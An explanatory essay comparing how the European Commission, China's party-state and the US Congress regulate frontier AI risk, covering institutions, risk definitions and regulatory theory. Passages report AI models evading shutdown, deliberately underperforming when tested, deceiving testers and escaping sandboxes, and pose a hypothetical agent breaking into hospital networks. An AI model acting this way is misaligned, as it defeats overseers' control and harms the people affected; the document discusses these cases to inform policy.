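# Why the European Commission, the Chinese Government and the US Congress Do or Do Not Regulate Frontier AI Risk

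## Who makes AI rules in Brussels, Beijing and Washington?

Frontier AI regulation aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models by placing legal duties on the companies that build them. Most of the rules date from 2024 or later. Much of the argument about them concerns three rule-makers: the European Commission in Brussels, the Chinese party-state in Beijing and the US Congress in Washington. American companies build the strongest models. Leading Chinese models were about three to eight months behind in mid-2026, according to assessments cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The EU has few frontier developers of its own, but American and Chinese developers sell into its market of some 450 million people.

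By December 2026, the EU had binding rules for the makers of frontier AI models and an office with the power to fine them. China had many binding AI rules, mostly about content and services offered to the public. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI risk.

### Frontier models and the rules aimed at them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that a single model can write, program, analyse documents and operate software, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. A model that led the field in 2024 may be ordinary two years later, so statutes need a firmer definition. Lawmakers have mostly chosen one based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the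 law presumes that a model above this threshold belongs to the top category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". California's frontier statute, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The Commission can therefore change the EU's threshold without a new law, and it can also designate a model that falls below it. One American bill sets its thresholds in dollars instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu's proposal would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million the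 year before.

A frontier-AI risk rule is a rule for developers of frontier models that is meant to prevent severe, large-scale harm. Such harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems acting outside human control. Most AI law covers other matters, such as deepfakes, biased hiring software, privacy and chatbots for children. These rules govern particular uses of AI, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

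The EU's AI Act regulates both particular uses of AI and frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists a ban on apps that generate non-consensual nude images and strict duties for software that sorts job applicants. The EU calls the job-applicant software "high-risk", a label that describes a use and has nothing to do with frontier models, for which the label is "systemic risk". The distinction matters because in 2026 the EU postponed many of its high-risk duties but not its frontier rules. Christoph (2026) explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the delay did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

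Government documents on AI also differ in whether they are binding or voluntary. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance may describe a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. All three governments have produced documents about frontier risk, so the comparison depends mainly on whether a company that disregards them breaks the law, and on who would then act.

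### Brussels: the proposer is also the enforcer

A European law on AI starts with the Commission, the EU's executive, because only the Commission may propose EU legislation, with a few exceptions. National governments, the European Parliament and citizens (by petition) can ask it for a proposal, but it may refuse if it gives reasons. A proposal becomes law only if the Parliament, which has 720 elected members, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, agree on the same text.

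In Parliament, a lead committee appoints a *rapporteur*, a member who drafts Parliament's position and represents it in negotiations. The other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to protect their interests. The full Parliament then votes by simple majority. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points, ambassadors handle the political ones, and ministers usually decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

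If Parliament and the Council disagree, there can be a second reading, with deadlines of three or four months and a higher threshold for amendments in Parliament (361 votes), and then a conciliation committee. The process rarely goes that far. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet informally in "trilogues", agree on a text and take it back for formal approval. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws pass at the first reading or the start of the second. In the parliamentary term that ended in 2024, every law did, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*.

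The time the EU takes to pass a law varies widely. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later, on 1 August 2024. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and the amended text was in force about eight months later, by 27 July 2026. Both went through the same steps, so the steps alone cannot explain the difference in pace.

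An EU regulation applies directly in every member state without needing a national law, though its provisions often take effect in stages. The AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

The EU departs from its usual pattern in enforcing its frontier rules. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, and they were slow to organise. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. For general-purpose models, the Commission enforces the rules alone, through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to fix or withdraw it, and the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide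 turnover. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

The Commission proposes the law, adjusts its threshold and punishes those who break it, but only Parliament and the Council can adopt the law. Either of them can also block a change to the threshold.

### Beijing: many issuers, ranked by force

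In China, the Communist Party's top leadership and central commissions set the direction of policy, and state bodies turn it into rules. Several of these bodies are involved in AI, and their interests differ.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full once a year. Its Standing Committee meets roughly every two months and passes most laws. A bill normally goes through three readings before the president promulgates it, but bills can move faster. Lawmakers gave a law against cross-border corruption its first reading on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and adopted it on 6 November. At the November session they also removed the minister of industry and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*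 (2026) lists no AI law among those adopted.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations and oversees the ministries. Under it, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI. The CAC is both a Party and a state office, which gives it unusual influence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for manufacturers, telecoms and software firms. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, tends to consider how much a rule would slow growth. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works out the technical details.

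The 2023 rules on generative AI show how these bodies work together. In April of that year the CAC published a draft that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data. Scholars criticised it publicly, and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July without a vote by any legislature, was much softer. Seven agencies signed it, with the CAC first and the NDRC second. According to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. TC260 then wrote the standards for how companies should comply.

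These faster rules have less legal force. China's Legislation Law sets out who may make each kind of rule and which rule prevails in a conflict. NPC Observer's *Amendments to China's "Statutory Constitution" of Lawmaking* (2023) describes the law as having "semi-constitutional status". The table ranks the instruments that matter for AI, strongest first.

| Instrument | Issuer | Legal force | Example |
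|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; can create severe penalties | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, but below laws | Regulations on network data security |
| Departmental measure | CAC or a ministry, often jointly | Binding, but below both; light penalties of its own | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities; TC260 drafts those on cybersecurity | Binding on technical detail | Labelling of AI-generated content |
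| Recommended standard, framework or guidance | TC260, ministries | No legal duty by itself | AI Safety Governance Framework |

A departmental measure may not contradict a law, and on its own authority it can impose little more than warnings and modest fines. Any heavier penalty has to be based on an existing law. To threaten a frontier developer with penalties on the European scale, Beijing would probably need the NPC, or at least the State Council, to act. Recommended standards, in the bottom row, can still matter a lot in practice once a regulator uses them to decide whether a service may launch.

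On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said the agency was speeding up legislation to cover AI models over their whole life cycle, along with safety standards, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese news item. Wang also promised transition periods to make compliance easier for companies.

### Washington: a legislature with no agency of its own

Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill, so a bill's introduction is weak evidence that it will pass. The leadership refers it to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend it and vote on it, or do nothing. A bill that leaves committee still needs floor time, which the majority's leaders control. Eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee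 this Summer*.

Both chambers must then pass identical text. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes out of 100. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Bills expire if they have not passed when a Congress ends, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They can set the agenda in both chambers from January, but they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. They are also well short of the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto by President Donald Trump, who prefers that AI companies police themselves.

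Congress differs from the Commission and the Chinese agencies in a more basic way, because it writes laws and oversees the executive but does not administer anything. The CAC can draft a measure, publish it and then call in a company that breaks it. The Commission can demand documents from OpenAI. No committee of Congress can order a developer to withdraw a model. Congress has to pass a law that gives the job to a department under the president, and the department then has to write its own rules. Lieu's bill would give the job to the Department of Homeland Security, which would have 90 days to write the rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. Under one of them, most measures would wait 18 months.

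Congress can use its oversight power immediately. Committees can summon executives and officials, subpoena documents and withhold money. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, in hearings about chips that may have reached China. Such hearings can embarrass a company and help lead to a law, but they do not impose safety duties on anyone.

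The president can act without Congress, within limits. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord with voluntary pledges on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for frontier models. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. States can also legislate, as California has.

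Inaction therefore takes a different form in each of the three. The Commission can fail to propose a rule or to enforce one it already has. The Chinese leadership can issue only guidance on a matter when it could have made law. For Congress, inaction nearly always means that a bill did not pass.

### Where each stands in December 2026

| | Binding frontier-AI risk rules in force | In draft | Who enforces |
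|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes: duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, applicable since August 2025 and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No new frontier law; the Commission can amend the compute threshold | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| China | None aimed specifically at frontier developers; binding measures cover public generative AI services and content | Legislation and safety standards announced, no AI law adopted | The CAC with other ministries, for the existing measures |
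| United States (federal) | None; a voluntary White House accord | Several bills in Congress, none passed | Nobody yet; the bills name the Commerce or Homeland Security departments |

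## What does each government count as a severe AI risk?

European law defines a severe AI risk mainly by what a model can do. The most detailed American draft defines it by how many people get hurt or how much property is lost. China's main document on the subject sorts risks by source and then grades them.

### The EU: risk that comes with capability

Article 3 of the AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model has such capabilities if they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products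 that other companies build on the model.

This definition doesn't specify a number of victims or a sum of money. The Act presumes that models above the 10^25 compute threshold pose systemic risk, but a provider can argue that its model does not. When deciding whether to designate a model below the threshold, the Commission can consider its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

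The Commission has been more specific about the harms. When enforcement of the AI Act began in August 2026, it named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the Act, also names all of these except threats to fundamental rights. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a company policy that adapts the Code's wording, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication, self-improvement and power-seeking among the possible causes.

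### The House draft: 50 people or $1 billion

Congress has no definition in force. The fullest proposed definition is in a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) summarises the draft as defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight.

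The two figures match those in California's frontier statute. They are easier to apply than Europe's "significant impact", at least after a disaster, when the injuries and damage can be counted. They help less beforehand, when a developer has to judge what is foreseeable. Nobody can forecast losses precisely enough to distinguish a model that might cause $900 million of damage, which falls outside the definition, from one that might cause $1.1 billion, which falls inside it.

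The draft's list is also shorter than the Commission's. It leaves out mass manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, however many people they affect.

### China: from invented facts to human survival

On 14 September 2026, the standards committee TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force of its own. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 worked under the CAC's guidance.

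TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has three classes of risk:

- **Inherent risks** are flaws in the technology itself, such as models that invent facts, poisoned training data, and weaknesses in chips and software.
- **Application risks** arise when people use or misuse AI. The 2026 version gives separate headings to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and to "embodied" AI such as robots.
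- **Secondary risks** are effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

Most risks in these classes are not severe by European or American standards. The same document covers both a chatbot's wrong answers and threats to human survival, and TC260 separates them by grading each risk. The grade depends on the setting in which the AI is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Version 2.0, from 2025, already had five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. In its 2026 principles, the committee also promises to study shared norms for "catastrophic risks", but it sets no threshold for them in deaths or money.

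Two items on the Chinese list have no counterpart in Brussels or Washington. The first is ideological security. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary on version 3.0, lists illegal information that threatens the state's ideology, along with "cognitive warfare" and the erosion of cultural diversity. The second is an interruption of supply. TC260's inherent risks include "certain countries" using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software, tools and services. Export controls are a policy of foreign governments, so calling them a flaw inherent in AI is hard to justify. Both concerns go back to version 1.0.

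In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six AI risks. The first was hostile forces using AI-made rumours against political and ideological security, and the fourth was foreign technology controls, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The others were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, strain on social governance and changes in warfare, and the list did not include loss of control.

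According to the OhmyNews commentary, Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. This contrast fits Chen's list well but version 3.0 less well, because TC260 describes models escaping human control in more detail than the House draft does. Europe's list also includes a political value of its own, fundamental rights.

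| | EU | US House draft (June 2026) | China's Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a risk severe | Frontier capability, plus harm that can spread at scale | Foreseeable harm above a fixed size | Its grade on a five-level scale |
| Main number | 10^25 training operations | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | No single threshold |
| CBRN harm and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
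| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as harmful autonomous action | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | No | Yes, as "cognitive warfare" |
| Ideological security | No | No | Yes |
| Supply cut-offs from export controls | No | No | Yes |
| Status | Law | Draft | Guidance |

### How "loss of control" changed between 2024 and 2026

Version 1.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024, lists only two classes of risk on its contents page, inherent and application. It treated loss of control as a future scenario. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the committee wrote that it could not rule out AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

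In September 2025 the committee added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence as the trigger for this. It also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Sheehan and Singer (2025) also saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

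The 2026 text describes part of the problem as already present. In the preface, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what humans can foresee and control. A separate item covers models that take system privileges without permission, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed note lists reported cases in which models altered or disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, or broke out of isolated environments into real outside systems to raise their test scores.

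The committee lists all of this under "model safety", three places below invented facts. It still classes the more distant scenario, AI escaping human control altogether, as a secondary risk. The new wording is less dramatic than the old but more useful to regulators. Engineers can test whether a model ignores a shutdown command, and regulators can write a standard about it, but neither is possible for self-awareness.

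Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. It distinguished between something no longer working as its rules or users intend and people losing the ability to steer it. Version 3.0 uses the term in both senses. The Chinese word *shikong* (失控, "out of control") describes both a single faulty robot in an automated warehouse and agents that escape direction. How often Chinese officials use the word is therefore a poor measure of how much they fear an AI takeover.

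### What word patterns can and cannot show

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

They moved a window 15 words wide along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. For each pair they calculated normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms meet with how often they would meet by chance:

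NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] / (−log₂ P(x, y))

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang dropped weakly linked pairs, with an exception for a few very common words, and drew the rest as a network. They then measured how many other terms each term connects to, and whether those terms are well connected.

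In the European network of terms, "high risk" has the most connections, and "safety" is closest to "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American network, "risk" is at the centre, the influential terms are sectors such as education, employment and finance, and "safety" is closest to "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). The Chinese network centres on *anquan*, which means both safety and security and is closest to "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. In their account, Europe treats AI as a product to certify, America as a system to optimise, and China as social infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it makes international coordination very hard.

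The evidence is uneven. The European link between safety and health is based on 715 windows of text that contain both terms. In the American corpus, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows, the number a single mention produces when windows are 15 words wide. The finding that Americans understand safety as an engineering property therefore depends on one mention of each word. The Chinese link between safety and stability is based on roughly nine mentions.

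The corpus is also a poor guide to frontier risk. "High risk" and the certification terms that dominate the European network come from the AI Act's rules on particular uses, not its rules on frontier models. Biden's order did not come from Congress, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The corpus also predates the House draft and Framework 3.0. On the most severe harms, the overlap in the table above fits better with the view of Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI. In The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Tse said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over framing and priorities.

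Word patterns reveal even less about motives. If Chinese drafters do habitually put "stability" next to "safety", they may fear unrest, they may be repeating a standard phrase from Party documents, or the regulator may be claiming authority over a new field. The score would be the same in all three cases. Guo and Zhang accept a related limit, that policy texts record an ideal of governance and may differ from what officials do.

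### One accident under three definitions

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent in a sealed environment. The agent finds a flaw in the environment, reaches the internet and breaks into a hospital network to get data that would help it finish its task. The hospitals' systems stop for a week, so staff postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere. Nobody dies or is seriously injured, and the damage comes to $300 million.

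Under the House draft, the accident would not count as a catastrophe. It meets the criteria for how the harm occurs, since the agent conducted a cyberattack and acted without oversight, but the loss is under a third of the $1 billion threshold. Much of that loss might also be lost income and repair work, which a court may not accept as property damage. The model may well pose a catastrophic risk, however, because that test concerns foreseeable risk. After such an accident, the developer could hardly claim that a worse one was unforeseeable, and a week without hospital systems could easily have seriously injured more than 50 patients.

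The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the damage. The accident also involves two of the harms the Commission names, cyber offence and loss of control. The Act separately defines a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property. The developer's best defence would be that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but this would be weak if the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe.

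Version 3.0 of the Chinese framework, written by TC260, fits the facts most closely. It describes agents that violate the rules while pursuing a legitimate task, form the intention to attack and break into information systems. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had already called for particular vigilance over models that bypass test environments and attack real systems, The Standard reported. The framework does not settle how severe the hospital accident was. Officials would have to grade it by setting, intelligence and scale, and the grade alone would create no penalty.

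Small changes to the facts would affect the three results differently. If the accident caused $1.1 billion in property damage, it would meet the American threshold, but its European status would stay the same. If the model were trained with half the compute of the European threshold, the American result would not change, but the model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it as such. The accident would stay on the Chinese list in both cases, though the larger loss might raise its grade.

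## Which theories explain why a government regulates or holds back?

The EU, China's framework and the House draft largely agree on the worst harms from AI, but only the EU has binding rules for frontier developers. The standard economic case for regulation, that a government should intervene when a market fails, cannot explain that difference. A market fails, for instance, when a product harms people who neither made nor bought it, and an AI model that helped someone build a biological weapon would be an extreme case.

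In *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe*, Giandomenico Majone (1994) granted that market failure often explains why regulation begins. But it does not explain why Washington and Brussels have different rules, because a dangerous model would be as dangerous to Americans as to Europeans. Uncertainty does not explain the difference either, because all three governments face what *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) calls the "Collingridge dilemma". A government can steer a young technology but does not yet know its effects, and by the time it knows them, the technology is difficult to change.

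Political scientists have asked what officials, legislators and companies gain or lose from a rule. US-China rivalry and public alarm after accidents also matter, but they affect governments whose incentives already differ.

### A regulator with little money

A government can extend its influence by spending or by making rules. Majone argues that the European Commission had to regulate more if it wanted a larger role, because it had little money to spend. In 1990 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had a budget of almost 47 billion ecu (the unit that preceded the euro), less than 1.3% of its members' combined GDP. More than 80% of that went to farming, regional aid and similar programmes, and the remainder was too small to fund an industrial policy. Writing rules cost the Commission very little by comparison, because the companies that had to comply paid most of the cost.

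Environmental law is his most striking case. The founding treaty did not mention the environment, yet the Commission introduced almost 200 environmental measures between 1967 and 1987, when a new treaty first gave the Community authority over the subject.

Majone (1997) argued in *From the Positive to the Regulatory State* that a regulator can gain power without a bigger budget. Parliaments vote on total spending every year, but nobody sets a similar limit on the total cost of rules. He contrasted regulators with agencies that hand out money, which may fit the well-known theory that bureaucrats try to maximise their budgets. In *From regulatory state to a democratic default* (2014), he went further, arguing that because EU rule-makers do not pay for their rules, the rules are often more numerous and detailed than any reasonably expected benefit could justify.

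Majone argues that national governments accept this because they do not trust one another's enforcement. Each is tempted to go easy on its own industry, and the others can hardly check, since regulators and companies bargain privately over what compliance means. The Commission deals with many companies across Europe and would lose credibility with all of them if it went easy on one.

Frontier AI fits this theory in one respect, since most of the companies that pay to comply with the EU's rules are foreign. Enforcement is harder to predict, because two of Majone's arguments conflict. In his account, the member states bore the cost of applying European rules, but the AI Office enforces the frontier rules itself and needs engineers and lawyers to do it. His budget argument therefore suggests that the Commission will write more rules than it enforces, while his credibility argument suggests that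 it will enforce them strictly.

### Why foreign companies might comply everywhere

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gave its name to the spread of EU rules beyond Europe through market forces alone. A later version, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), sets out the conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to follow different standards in different places.

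If these conditions hold, companies adopt the EU's standard worldwide without any other government requiring it. Some then lobby their own governments to copy it, so that competitors that do not sell in Europe bear the same costs.

A frontier model only partly meets the last condition. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, so safety tests before release serve every market. But reports to the AI Office serve only Europe, and a developer can release a model late there or not at all. The leading American developers also seem to have little incentive to lobby for a federal copy of the EU's rules, because they already sell in Europe and the copy would burden few rivals who do not sell there.

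Bradford's theory explains the reach of European rules better than the motive behind them. She rejects the charge of "regulatory imperialism" and describes the EU's influence abroad mainly as a by-product of building a single market that reflects European preferences. She expects the main limits on this influence to come from divisions inside the EU. A large market does not automatically make a government a regulatory power. In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, she called being one a conscious choice. The United States and China also have huge markets, and their governments could make the same choice.

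### What companies want from a regulator

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This is the theory of regulatory capture, although Stigler's article never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

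Stigler argued that a politically powerful industry may want regulation rather than cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas a licence keeps them out. When he wrote, the American aviation regulator had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states set looser truck weight limits where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter limits where trucks competed most directly with railways. Road quality also affected the limits, so the public interest played some part.

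Voters do not stop this because few of them have a reason to follow the details. ProMarket (2021) traces this argument to Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI developers $200 million a year and would be worth $10 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $3.4 billion a year and the developers would lose $1 billion. Each developer has good reason to hire lobbyists, but few citizens will give up an afternoon for $10, especially as they would get the benefit even if they did nothing.

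Olson's argument identifies the likely winners but not what they want. Frontier developers might seek rules that keep competitors out, or no rules at all. Safety rules can also favour large companies unintentionally. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who holds a milder version of Stigler's view. Large drug companies can afford the tests that American regulators require more easily than small innovators can, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to leave the market.

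Frontier rules based on training compute at first bind only the biggest developers, which is hard to explain with a simple theory of regulatory capture. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Incumbents could therefore benefit merely because a government fails to update the threshold.

### Dean Ball's case against a central regulator

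Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, uses public-choice economics, which treats officials and politicians as having interests of their own. He worries less about AI companies than about other actors. He accepts that regulators tend to defer to the companies they oversee, which know more than the regulators do, but observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

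Teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies all stand to lose business to AI. A single regulator with power over general-purpose models would be a "legal chokepoint" where all of them could press for restrictions. A profession might demand, for example, that a licensed member review whatever AI produces in its field. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

Ball also expects Congress to underfund a regulator. The Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips has often had support from both parties, but he says it still lacked adequate funding and relied on outdated computer systems. He proposes instead that the government authorise and oversee competing private bodies. Developers who chose to submit to one of them would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models.

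Ball does not oppose frontier safety rules in principle, and argues that free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse. His objection is strongest against an agency with general authority over AI. A law limited to severe harm would give lawyers or teachers much less to lobby for, since testing models for biological-weapons knowledge would not protect any profession. His own scheme is also open to capture, because developers who can choose their overseer may choose a lenient one. Ball anticipates this and proposes safeguards, but they depend on the government supervising the private overseers well, and he doubts that it can supervise companies well.

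### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that a badly placed rule can be worse than none. Their model has two companies. A developer builds a general model to a safety level β₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and brings it to a final level β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀. Revenue is r for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share δ of it. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds, so their profits are:

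Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both before they start. Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer builds to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires only the specialist to meet a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop investing in safety, because the law requires the specialist to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and final safety drops to 0.49.

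With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, a loss of up to about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 improves safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the law requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this, because once the developer had built to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. A law prevents this, so both companies benefit, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

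The result depends on assumptions that fit severe risk poorly. Customers in the model pay for safety, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers. If r is close to zero, neither company invests much in safety even without regulation, so a weak rule can't reduce that investment much. The model also assumes that the specialist can repair whatever the developer neglected, which is hard to imagine when a tutoring app runs on an AI model that can explain how to make a pathogen. Finally, the model takes the regulator's rules as given, so it cannot explain why a government would choose a weak one.

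Stigler's capture theory can fill that gap. In the example, the developer's profit rises by almost a third under the weak rule, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for that rule. Combined with Stigler's theory, Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that frontier developers will prefer rules on the uses of AI to rules on the models themselves.

### Congress: positions, credit and vetoes

David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) assumes that members of Congress want above all to be re-elected. In Mayhew's account, they improve their chances by advertising their names, claiming credit for benefits, and taking positions that voters like. Credit is easiest to claim for something voters can see and trace to one member, such as a bridge.

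If a frontier safety law worked, it would prevent a disaster, and members of Congress would have no visible achievement to claim credit for. Taking a position is much easier. A member can introduce a bill or question a chief executive on television and get most of the electoral benefit whether or not a law follows. Mayhew's theory therefore predicts many bills and hearings on frontier AI but few laws. It also predicts that Congress will act sooner on problems with visible victims, such as deepfakes or chatbots that harm children.

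George Tsebelis offers a different explanation in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. On an imaginary scale, 0 means no duties for developers and 10 means a government licence for every model. The law today is at 0, and each player prefers whichever law is closer to its own ideal point. A House majority whose ideal is 6 would accept any point on the scale. A Senate whose ideal is 3 would accept anything up to 6. A president whose ideal is 1 would accept only laws below 2, so only a weak law can pass. If the president's ideal is 0, no new law can pass.

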